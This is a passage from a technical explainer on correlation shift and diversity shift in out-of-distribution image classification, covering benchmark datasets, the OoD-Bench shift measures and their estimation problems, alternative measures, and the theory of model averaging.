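# Correlation shift and diversity shift: why two kinds of out-of-distribution failure need different remedies

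## Two ways in which test data can differ from training data

Correlation shift and diversity shift are two ways in which the data a machine-learning model is used on can differ from its training data. Under correlation shift, a misleading cue from the training data appears again but is no longer paired with the same answer. Under diversity shift, the new data contain styles, places or conditions that were absent from the training data. Either shift can cause an image classifier that did well on ordinary tests to fail. Researchers have proposed many training methods to address these failures, but most were designed for only one of the two shifts.

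### What ordinary training assumes

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a label $y$, such as "cow". The usual way to train one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer pools $n$ labelled examples, picks a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, and adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

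Empirical risk minimization (ERM) ignores where each example came from, so it can rely on any property of the image that lowers the average training loss.

ERM's guarantee holds when training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, and developers usually arrange this by shuffling their data before they split it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that shuffling also discards information. The NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions. When researchers built MNIST, the popular set of handwritten digits, from that data, they mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. This removed the information about which properties of a digit stay the same from writer to writer.

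The alternative is to keep the sources apart. An environment (or domain) is a set of data collected under one set of conditions: one hospital, one camera, one drawing style. Out-of-distribution testing means training on some environments and testing on another that the model has never seen. Arjovsky and colleagues write the goal as a low value of

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e} R^e(f),$$

where $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss in environment $e$ and the maximum runs over all the environments that could arise, including those for which nobody has data.

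That goal would be unreachable if everything could change, so work in this area assumes that something stays fixed. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every environment, and a nuisance feature is one that does not determine the label. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an airplane, which is an airplane whatever its colour and whether it is flying or parked. When a nuisance feature is correlated with the label in the training data, the correlation is called spurious, and ERM will use it to predict the label.

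### One classifier, two failures

Suppose a classifier is trained on animal photographs in which every cow stands on grass and the beach pictures all show other animals, such as dogs and horses. Background is then an excellent cue, and often an easier one to learn than the animal's shape. When the classifier is tested on a picture of a cow on a beach, it labels the cow "dog". This error is due to correlation shift, because beaches also appeared in the training data but their relation to the label has changed.

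Diversity shift occurs, for example, when all the training pictures are photographs and the test pictures are pencil sketches. The sketches have pencil strokes instead of the fur, colour and shading seen in the photographs, and the training set did not determine how the classifier should respond to pencil strokes. Unlike in correlation shift, no cue has switched from one class to another.

The same test picture can be an example of either shift, depending on the training data. If the training set had contained no beaches, the cow on the beach would be a case of diversity shift. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial recognition service on pictures of cows. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore"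 and not "cow". We can't tell from the picture and the labels alone which shift caused the error.

Real spurious correlations are rarely perfect. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, imagine that 90% of cows appear on grass and 90% of camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the background would then be right 90% of the time but wrong about every cow on sand. Many researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and nuisance value, and report the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. This worst-group accuracy would be zero for the background classifier.

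Exceptions such as a few cows on sand in the training set are evidence that sand does not rule out a cow. Data from several environments can provide similar evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that cows stand in green pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, and this variation shows that the background is unstable. If cows *always* stand on grass, as in the running case, there are no exceptions and no variation, and the problem is much harder. A set of photographs contains no comparable evidence about pencil sketches. The most a developer can do is collect several styles and hope that what they have in common also holds for the next one.

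### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence comes from eight image datasets. Four of them test models under new conditions:

- PACS has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object and creature in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced it as a harder test than the datasets before it, and the usual procedure is to train on three styles and test on the fourth.
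- OfficeHome has 15,588 pictures in 65 classes, again in four domains: art, clipart, product pictures and real-world pictures. Researchers hold out one domain at a time, as with PACS.
- Terra Incognita consists of wildlife pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that motion or heat sets off. Benchmark suites use 24,788 pictures from four of the camera locations and test on a location absent from training.
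- Camelyon17 consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes it, is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Models train on patches from three hospitals and face patches from another, where the main difference, according to *WILDS* (2020), lies in how the laboratory stained the tissue.

The other four test models under changed correlations:

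- Colored MNIST shows handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Colour predicts the label well in training and points the wrong way at test time.
- CelebA holds more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities; the usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the nuisance feature. In the version that Ye and colleagues use, the first training environment has 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men, and the test set has 362 of each.
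- Waterbirds consists of composites, whose makers pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water so that most waterbirds in training have water behind them. Three species labelled as waterbirds are in fact landbirds, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes, so some of the error that papers report on it comes from the labels.
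- NICO consists of photographs of animals and vehicles in contexts such as "in water" or "on snow". Ye and colleagues put 400 animals and 10 vehicles on grass in the first training environment, with the reverse on the beach, and flip both imbalances in the test set.

In the original Terra Incognita experiments, which used 20 cameras in the American Southwest, Beery and colleagues measured an error of 19.06% on new pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% on pictures from unfamiliar ones. Differences in background are an obvious possible cause. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at unfamiliar ones, a larger increase in relative terms. Either the background left in the box is enough to cause the extra errors, or other things that change with the camera, such as lighting and viewpoint, also matter. The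 overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of locations and probably does not explain the gap.

NICO shows that the kind of shift depends on how someone splits the data, not on the images themselves. *EiHi Net* (2022) uses the same dataset to study diversity shift by training on eight of the ten contexts and testing on the other two.

### How Colored MNIST works

Colored MNIST comes up in nearly every argument about correlation shift, and its numbers matter. Arjovsky and colleagues built it in three steps:

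1. Give each digit a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. The shape of the digit now agrees with the label only 75% of the time.
3. Choose the colour from the final label, so that it agrees with the label in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

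In training, therefore, colour predicts the label better than shape does. A rule based only on colour would score 85% on the two training environments together and 10% at test time, while a rule based only on shape would score 75% everywhere. ERM came close to the colour rule, scoring 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, where random guessing would score 50%. When trained on grey versions of the images, so that it could not use colour, ERM scored 73.0% at test.

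Colored MNIST is deliberately extreme. The label noise ensures that any method that only minimises training error will prefer colour, and the correlation reverses at test time rather than just weakening. Success on it shows that a method can discard a cue that varies between training environments. It is weak evidence that the method will work on photographs, where nobody has deliberately made the core feature less predictive than the spurious one.

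### Two lines of research that grew up apart

One line of work is called domain generalisation. Ye and colleagues cite papers on it from as early as 2011, and PACS became one of its usual tests. Most of its methods are designed to learn internal features that are similar across all the training domains, on the theory that such features will also suit a new domain.

The other line of research began with causal inference. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, searches for a set of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment and treats them as candidates for its causes. This works for a table of meaningful variables but is hard to apply to images, because single pixels do not cause anything of interest and the search grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Invariant Risk Minimization* tried to extend the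 idea to features that a neural network learns, and used Colored MNIST as its demonstration.

Work on group robustness also addresses spurious correlations, but more directly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trains a model to do well on its worst group and tests it on Waterbirds and CelebA. The method needs a group label for each training example. Because these labels can be expensive or missing, Zhang and colleagues, among others, have looked for ways to infer the groups from the mistakes of an ERM model. Stable learning, a smaller line of work that includes NICO, reweights the training examples to weaken the influence of context.

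Each school mostly tested its methods on its own datasets, which hid their failures on other datasets. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *DecAug*, ran methods from several schools on PACS, Colored MNIST and NICO and found that some that did well on PACS did very badly on Colored MNIST. They attributed this to two kinds of shift, which they named correlation shift and diversity shift, and noted that real data, including NICO, often show both. Six months later, *OoD-Bench*, which shares several authors with *DecAug*, defined the two shifts as quantities that one can estimate for a dataset. Later work has adopted the distinction. For instance, *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) uses it to define its scope and calls correlation shift the less explored of the two.

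### How the older terms relate to the pair

The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers already had names for changes in either factor. If only $P(X)$ changes, the shift is usually called covariate shift. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so that the same input deserves a different label, it is called concept shift.

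Diversity shift is the kind of covariate shift in which a nuisance feature takes values outside its training support (the set of values that had non-zero probability in training). Arjovsky and colleagues single out covariate shift with disjoint supports as a hard case. Without prior knowledge, they see no reason to expect a model to work outside the supports it trained on.

The second match fails on the running example. A cow on a beach is a cow in every environment, so $P(Y \mid X)$ for the whole picture has not changed. The probability of a cow *given a beach* has changed, but it conditions on only one feature of the picture. The beach and the sketches are both covariate shift in the older vocabulary, which therefore does not distinguish between them.

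Colored MNIST is different because its labels are noisy. For example, the shape and colour of a red 7 both suggest label 1. If the two labels are equally common, the chance that its label really is 1 is about 96% in the second training environment and 25% in the test environment, so this is concept shift in the full sense. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant without concept shift. It assigns colours at random and then keeps or drops each image with a probability that depends on whether colour and label agree. The link between colour and label then varies between environments, but each image's correct label stays the same, provided the digit fully determines it. Correlation shift can therefore occur with or without concept shift.

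Subpopulation shift, the third of the older terms, means that the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. This covers most benchmarks for correlation shift. In CelebA, for example, blond men are rare among blond people in the training data but make up half of them in the test data. The term is broader than correlation shift in one respect, because the proportions can also change without changing any correlation with the label. If beach pictures of every animal become more common by the same factor, a rare background becomes common but is no more predictive of the animal than before. A study that appeared at about the same time as *OoD-Bench* treats this as a separate kind of shift, called low-data drift. Subpopulation shift is also narrower than correlation shift in another respect, because Zhang and colleagues assume at least one training example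 from every group, and a training set in which cows *always* stand on grass has no example of a cow on a beach.

The new terms are useful for choosing a training method only if they predict which methods will work, and Ye and colleagues think they do. None of the methods they compared did consistently better than ERM on both kinds of dataset. They attribute this to the methods addressing different problems, so a remedy for one shift often does nothing for the other.

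## Defining and measuring the two shifts

Ye and colleagues define both shifts in terms of nuisance values, such as the colour red or a beach background. For each value, they ask whether it occurs in both the training and test environments and, if so, whether it goes with the same labels in each. They wrote a formula for each shift, estimated both shifts for eleven datasets, and used the estimates to sort the datasets into two groups.

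### The formulas

Write $p$ for probabilities in the training environment and $q$ for probabilities in the test environment. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of nuisance values $z$ that only one environment contains, so that $p(z)\,q(z) = 0$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of nuisance values that both contain. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} \left|p(z) - q(z)\right| dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\left|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)\right| dz$$

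At every value in $\mathcal{S}$, either $p$ or $q$ is zero, so $|p(z)-q(z)|$ is the frequency of the value in the environment where it occurs. Diversity shift is therefore the average of the share of training data whose nuisance values are missing from the test data and the share of test data whose nuisance values are missing from the training data. It reaches 1 only when the two environments have no nuisance values in common.

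In the formula for correlation shift, the sum over $y$ compares the mix of labels for a given nuisance value in training with the mix at test time. With two labels, this sum is twice the change in the probability of label 1, and the factor ½ undoes the doubling. The square root is a weight that limits the contribution of features that are rare in either environment. Like diversity shift, correlation shift always lies between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would be viable.

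The formulas assume that the rule assigning labels to core features is the same in both environments and that each label has the same frequency in both. If the label frequencies differ, one can reweight the examples to make them match, so a change in the mix of labels affects neither score.

### A three-colour example

Suppose that half the training images are red and half are green. The probability of label 1 is 0.9 given red and 0.1 given green. Both labels are then equally common, and they stay equally common in each of these test sets:

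| Test set | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Half red, half green, with the correlation reversed | 0 | 0.8 |
| All blue | 1 | 0 |
| Half blue, a quarter red, a quarter green, with the red and green correlation reversed | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| All red | 0.25 | 0.28 |

When the correlation reverses, each colour has a weight of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$ and a label difference of $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, so the correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 1.6) = 0.8$. When blue images replace half of the test images, they add $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of diversity shift. They also lower the weight of red and green to $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.35$ each, which reduces the correlation shift to about 0.57.

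The model saw red in training, but the all-red test set still scores 0.25 for diversity because green is missing. Its correlation shift arises because red now appears equally often with both labels. A missing colour does not harm a classifier by itself, so the diversity score does not measure how much of the test data is unfamiliar.

The all-or-nothing split between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is another oddity. Suppose half of the test pictures show beaches. If no training picture does, beaches contribute 0.25 to diversity shift. If one training picture in 10,000 does, beaches contribute nothing to diversity shift and at most $\sqrt{0.0001 \times 0.5} \approx 0.007$ to correlation shift. A few beach pictures therefore remove almost all of the beaches' contribution to the two measures, though they probably teach a classifier very little.

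### Estimating the shifts from images

Nobody has a complete list of the nuisance values in a set of photographs, so Ye and colleagues let a neural network find features that differ between the environments. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample the two environments equally, and balance the labels within each.
2. Train a network to tell which environment an example came from. One part of the network turns the image into eight numbers, its features. Another part takes those numbers together with the label and predicts the environment.
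3. Fit a smooth probability density to the features from each environment. The method, kernel density estimation, puts a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps.
4. Split the feature values by whether the two densities overlap there.
5. Approximate the two integrals by averaging over 10,000 randomly drawn feature values.

The network needs the label in step 2 because it can't detect a reversed correlation from colour alone. In the three-colour example, both environments are half red and half green, and only the combination of colour and label distinguishes them.

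Ye and colleagues compared the three ImageNet variants with the original ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged their estimates over five runs.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet (six domains) | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
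| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| ImageNet-A (natural photographs that models find hard) | 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new test set that looks like the old one) | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most of the datasets have one score at or near zero, so Ye and colleagues describe them as "dominated" by the other shift. The term is relative, since OfficeHome belongs to the diversity group with a score of only 0.17. In their view, a high score indicates which methods are likely to do better than others, but does not mean that the dataset is hard.

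To check the estimator, they changed the colours of Colored MNIST by hand. They set the strength of the link between colour and label to 0.1 in a single training environment and varied it from 0.9 down to 0.1 in the test environment. Applied to colour alone, the formula for correlation shift gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which are in the right order, though the nonzero ones are 10% to 20% too low. The estimated diversity shift stayed at zero throughout. When they kept the link unchanged and made the test digits blue instead, diversity shift rose to 0.93 and correlation shift was zero.

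Older measures did worse on the same test. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match the other, was 0.08 for the strongest correlation shift and 0.06 for no shift. The Non-i.i.d. Index, which came with the NICO dataset, fell from 1.40 to 0.39 as the correlation shift disappeared. But it also rose to 10.76 for the blue digits, and because it is a single number, a reader could not tell from its value which kind of shift was present.

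### Problems with the estimates

The score for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error bar covers most of the scale. For PACS, Ye and colleagues repeated the estimate with three networks from the EfficientNet family, and 15 of the 60 results were also above 1, with a highest value of 2.68. Random sampling in the last step is a likely cause, because the estimator divides by the density at each sampled point and a few points with very low density can dominate the average.

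The results also depend on how long the network trains. On Colored MNIST, one EfficientNet gave correlation shift estimates between 0.16 and 0.77 after 500 epochs and between 0.82 and 0.98 after 4,000. Ye and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the features of an infinitely wide network converge to a single solution, and their small networks gave fairly stable results, but networks of ordinary size evidently don't always behave this way. In all of these runs, diversity shift on Colored MNIST stayed below 0.01 and correlation shift on PACS stayed below 0.02, so the estimates are much better evidence of *which* shift a dataset has than of how large it is.

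For the ImageNet variants, even the estimate of which shift dominates looks doubtful. ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions, which ought to make it resemble PACS, but its correlation score is more than three times its diversity score. A network should easily tell sculptures and cartoons from photographs, so the low diversity score looks more like a fault in the estimator than a property of the data.

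The estimate for ImageNet-V2 is harder to judge. Neural networks lose accuracy on this dataset although people can barely see a difference from the original, and Ye and colleagues suggest that its correlation shift of 0.49 helps explain why. That value is nearly as large as the one for Colored MNIST, which is implausible for two collections that look alike. Some of it could be noise, because the estimator needs a separate density for every class in each environment, and with 1,000 classes each density is based on few images. Random errors in those densities don't cancel, because the formula adds up absolute differences. Comparing two random samples of ImageNet, with the same number of images per class, would help show how much of the estimate is noise.

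The cut-offs in step 4 are another weak point, because Ye and colleagues set them by hand. A feature value counts towards diversity shift if its density in either environment is below $10^{-12}$, towards correlation shift if both densities are above $5 \times 10^{-4}$, and towards neither otherwise. A standard normal distribution over eight independent features has a peak density of only about $6 \times 10^{-4}$, just above the higher cut-off. Unless the network's features cluster tightly, the estimator could miss a lot of overlap, and with it some correlation shift.

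### Rare values that become common

Low-data drift, in which a rare nuisance value becomes common, counts as neither shift if the value's relation to the label stays the same.

Suppose colour is unrelated to the label, and 99% of the training images are red and 1% green, while the test set has the reverse proportions. Both colours occur in both environments, so diversity shift is zero. Each colour also appears equally often with both labels in each environment, so correlation shift is zero too. A classifier that has seen few green images might still misclassify 30% of them, but only 1% of the red ones. Its error would rise from 1.3% in training to 29.7% at test time.

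The gap comes from the definitions, not the estimator. Ye and colleagues describe core features as those that occur in both environments and have the same relation to the label in each. Green meets both conditions in this example. The study that named low-data drift lists three kinds of shift, which Ye and colleagues describe as very similar to their own two, but the example shows that the match is incomplete.

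### One feature or the whole input

Correlation shift without concept shift, as with the cow on the beach, is possible whenever core features settle the label. Suppose the input consists of a core feature $z_1$ and a nuisance feature $z_2$, and the core feature settles the label: $y = f(z_1)$. Given the whole input, the probability of label $y$ is 1 if $f(z_1) = y$ and 0 otherwise, in every environment. Given only the nuisance feature, it is

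$$P(y \mid z_2) = \sum_{z_1:\, f(z_1) = y} P(z_1 \mid z_2),$$

which depends on how often the core and nuisance features occur together.

Reversing the correlation in the three-colour example can leave $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. If the shape of the digit determines the label without error, a red 7 has label 1 both in training and at test time. The share of images that are red and have label 1 still falls from 45% to 5%, and $P(\text{label 1} \mid \text{red})$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

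*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of interpretable models, calls correlation shift a latent shift. In its account, a hidden variable affects both the label and some of the features, and the correlation between them changes when the hidden variable changes.

The choice of $z$ also affects the score. If $z$ stands for shape and colour together, every combination occurs in both environments and keeps its label, so *both* formulas give zero in a textbook case of correlation shift. Ye and colleagues rule this out in their definition by restricting $z$ to nuisance features, but their estimator uses whatever features the network learns. Those features could include the digit's shape, even though the network receives the label separately and so doesn't need it.

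This may explain why the estimates in the colour check were too low. Colored MNIST flips 25% of its labels, so $P(Y \mid X)$ does change there. If the variants kept that noise, the formula applied to shape and colour together gives 0.65, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.17 for the four shifted test sets, close to the estimates of 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The agreement could be a coincidence, because smoothing the densities would also lower the estimates.

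### Measures that compare labelling rules

Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, introduced a larger successor to NICO with 80 categories and about 232,000 images, along with two measures of their own. Their covariate-shift measure looks for the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two environments. If any classifier is allowed and every error costs 1, it equals

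$$\frac{1}{2}\int \left|p(x) - q(x)\right| dx,$$

where $x$ is the whole input. Their concept-shift measure is the share of inputs on which the training and test labelling rules disagree. One can calculate that share over the training inputs or the test inputs, and they report the smaller and the larger result.

Covariate shift and concept shift differ from the two shifts in *OoD-Bench*, because the covariate measure combines correlation shift and diversity shift in one number. With noise-free digits, reversing the colours (a correlation shift) gives a covariate shift of 0.8, and turning every digit blue (a diversity shift) gives 1, while concept shift is zero in both cases.

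The two pairs of measures also give different results for PACS. Ye and colleagues estimated its correlation shift at 0.00. Zhang, He and colleagues report a covariate shift of 0.325 and a concept shift between 0.434 and 0.537, compared with 0.152 to 0.192 for their own dataset. But a sketch and a photograph of a dog have the same label in PACS, so it is hard to see how the labelling rules could differ for half the images.

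This is probably because of how they estimate the labelling rules. They train one model on the source domains and another on the target domain, then treat the models as the rules. A model trained on photographs will make many mistakes on sketches, and each mistake looks like a difference between the rules. A failure to generalise under diversity shift therefore appears as concept shift.

Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that neither a better model nor more data from the training distribution would solve this problem. Training data determine $P(Y \mid X = x)$ only for inputs in the training support. Outside the support, any value is equally consistent with the training distribution, so an average over test inputs there has no definite value.

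*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) tests this. In one experiment, the inputs moved away from their original support while the relation between input and label stayed fixed. A score based on exchanging models between environments should have stayed near zero, but it rose to 0.051 for a shift of size 2 and 0.346 for a shift of size 4. With rotated images, a version that exchanged the final layers of neural networks reached 0.80. The paper's own measure, based on models trained to distinguish two distributions, stayed within 0.002 of zero in the first experiment. The PACS figures in *NICO++* come from a similar exchange of models, so a large part of them could be the same kind of error.

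Chen and Xia solve the problem by comparing labels at *neighbouring* inputs. They use optimal transport, which pairs up the points of two distributions so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, plus a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. If $\gamma^*$ is this pairing, their concept shift is

$$S_{\text{Cpt}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_S,\, x_T) \sim \gamma^*}\left[W_1\!\left(P_S(Y \mid x_S),\, P_T(Y \mid x_T)\right)\right],$$

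where $x_S$ is a training input, $x_T$ is its partner in the test data, and $W_1$ is the cost of turning one label distribution into the other. Each conditional probability now refers to an input that its own environment contains, so the average is well defined even if the supports don't overlap.

The result still depends on how distance is measured. If distance reflects mainly shape, a red 7 in the training data will be paired with a blue 7, and the labels will agree. If it reflects mainly colour, the red 7 could be paired with any blue digit, and about half of the labels will disagree. Noisy labels can also inflate the estimate, because in practice the method compares pairs of individual labels rather than full distributions.

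Chen and Xia derive an upper bound on the test error from their two shifts, the training error, and constants for how sharply the model and the loss can change. They calculated this bound repeatedly during training on Colored MNIST and PACS, using each model's features as the input. The bound followed the test error closely on Colored MNIST. It was much looser on PACS, though it still moved in the same direction as the test error.

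### Measures that start from a model's errors

A large shift may not harm a particular model. For example, a classifier that uses only the shape of a digit performs just as well when the colours are reversed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore breaks down the drop in performance rather than the change in the data.

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ under each. The two losses are comparable only at inputs that both distributions contain. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution $M$, with density proportional to $p(x)\,q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which favours inputs that are common in both. The change in loss is then

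$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{familiar but harder inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation to the label}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_M[R_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}$$

Estimating the terms involves training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then giving more weight to the examples it cannot confidently assign to either set.

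Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. In one experiment, they deliberately left education out of the inputs. A model trained on West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and label. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The relation had seemed to change only because the inputs were incomplete, just as a digit's colour without its shape is an unstable guide to its label.

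In another experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25. The method attributed most of the loss to new or rare inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included some older people, but too few, familiar but harder inputs accounted for a larger share of the loss. Reweighting the existing examples then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. This second case is low-data drift, which both formulas in *OoD-Bench* would miss if the relation to the label stayed the same.

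One can also replace the whole input with any feature of it, such as colour. In the test set that is half blue with the remaining colours reversed, a classifier that answers 1 for red and 0 for green sees its error rise from 10% to 70%. Conditioning on colour, the changed relation to the label adds 80 percentage points. The diversity shift, which is the arrival of blue, reduces the error by 20 points because the classifier is right about half of the blue digits and only a tenth of the others.

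The choice of feature matters in practice too. Cai and colleagues compared ERM with DANN for identifying land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. DANN uses unlabelled test images to learn features with similar distributions in both periods. With DANN, less of the loss came from changes in the feature distribution, as intended, but more came from a changed relation between features and labels, and DANN did no better than ERM overall. The images were the same for both models, so the mix of shifts depended on the features that each had learned.

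### Separating label frequency from appearance

All of the measures so far consider inputs first and then labels given inputs. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, reverse the order. They separate how common each class is from what its members look like. If $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$ and $P_c$ is the distribution of its features, the error in a new domain is at most

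$$R_{\text{train}} + \sum_c \left|\pi_{\text{new}}(c) - \pi_{\text{train}}(c)\right| R_{\text{train},c} + L\sum_c \pi_{\text{new}}(c)\, W_1\!\left(P_{\text{new},c},\, P_{\text{train},c}\right).$$

Here $R_{\text{train},c}$ is the training error on class $c$, $L$ is a constant that limits how fast the loss can change, and $W_1$ is again a transport cost.

The sum over class frequencies accounts for changes in how common each class is, such as differences in the abundance of animal species between habitats. Ye and colleagues assume these frequencies stay the same. Each change is multiplied by the training error on that class, so it does little damage if the model is already accurate on the classes involved.

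The sum over appearances, however, does not separate correlation shift from diversity shift. Suppose the only feature is colour and any two colours are one unit apart. Reversing the correlation moves label 1 from 90% red to 10% red, at a transport cost of 0.8. An all-blue test set has a transport cost of 1. Both transport costs enter the bound in the same place, and Yeom and colleagues reduce both with the same training loss, which pulls the features of each class together across the training domains.

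## Theory of diversity shift: unconstrained predictions and the remedies for them

Photographs don't determine how a classifier should label a pencil sketch, so two networks with the same design and training photographs can be equally accurate on new photographs but disagree about the sketch. Remedies for diversity shift either average out such disagreements or give the model more information about unfamiliar inputs.

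### Why equally good models disagree

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, work this out for logistic regression. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With labels $y$ of $1$ and $-1$, training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

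$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top x}\right).$$

Gradient descent does this in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single example, that direction is a multiple of the input $x$. The weights can therefore move only in directions that some combination of training inputs spans, and if a feature is zero in every training input, its weight never changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that training ends at

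$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data, and the other term is the part of the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ that lies outside the space $W$ of the training inputs.

Suppose a model uses two features: shape, which is 1 for a dog and −1 for a horse, and the amount of pencil stroke, which is 0 in every photograph. Training gives shape a weight of 2 in every run, but the weight on pencil stroke stays at its random starting value, say 3 in one run and −3 in another. The two models agree on every photograph, so no test on photographs can show which is better. For a sketch of a horse with a stroke value of 1, the weighted sums are $-2 + 3 = 1$ and $-2 - 3 = -5$, so the first model classifies it as a dog and the second as a horse.

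### Splitting the error into four parts

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this disagreement to explain why averaging several models helps on some datasets but not others. It measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer.

Take one test input with correct answer $y$. Let $f$ be the prediction of a model from a randomly chosen training run, and let $\bar{f}$ be the average prediction over all possible runs. The error $y - f$ equals $(y - \bar{f}) - (f - \bar{f})$. Squaring this and averaging over runs removes the cross term, because $f - \bar{f}$ averages to zero:

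$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - f)^2\right] = \underbrace{(y - \bar{f})^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f - \bar{f})^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the error that the runs have in common, and variance is the amount by which they differ.

Now average the predictions of $M$ models. The expected prediction is still $\bar{f}$, so the bias stays the same. The variance of the average is $1/M^2$ times the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, which comes to

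$$\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}.$$

The covariance is high if two runs tend to deviate from $\bar{f}$ in the same direction. It can't exceed the variance, so averaging predictions never raises the expected squared error. If all runs give the same prediction, the covariance equals the variance and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

An ensemble of this kind has to run all $M$ networks on every input. Weight averaging is cheaper, because it averages the $M$ sets of weights and runs the single network that results. Near the average weights $\bar{\theta}$, the prediction of model $m$ is roughly $f(\bar{\theta}) + \nabla f^\top(\theta_m - \bar{\theta})$. The differences $\theta_m - \bar{\theta}$ sum to zero, so the gradient terms cancel when one averages over the models. What remains is of the order of $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any model's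 weights and the average. The complete decomposition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right] + O(\bar{\Delta}^2),$$

where $\bar{\Delta}^2$, the locality term, is the expected value of $\Delta^2$.

Here are two invented cases in which a single model has an error of 0.20. The locality term is left out.

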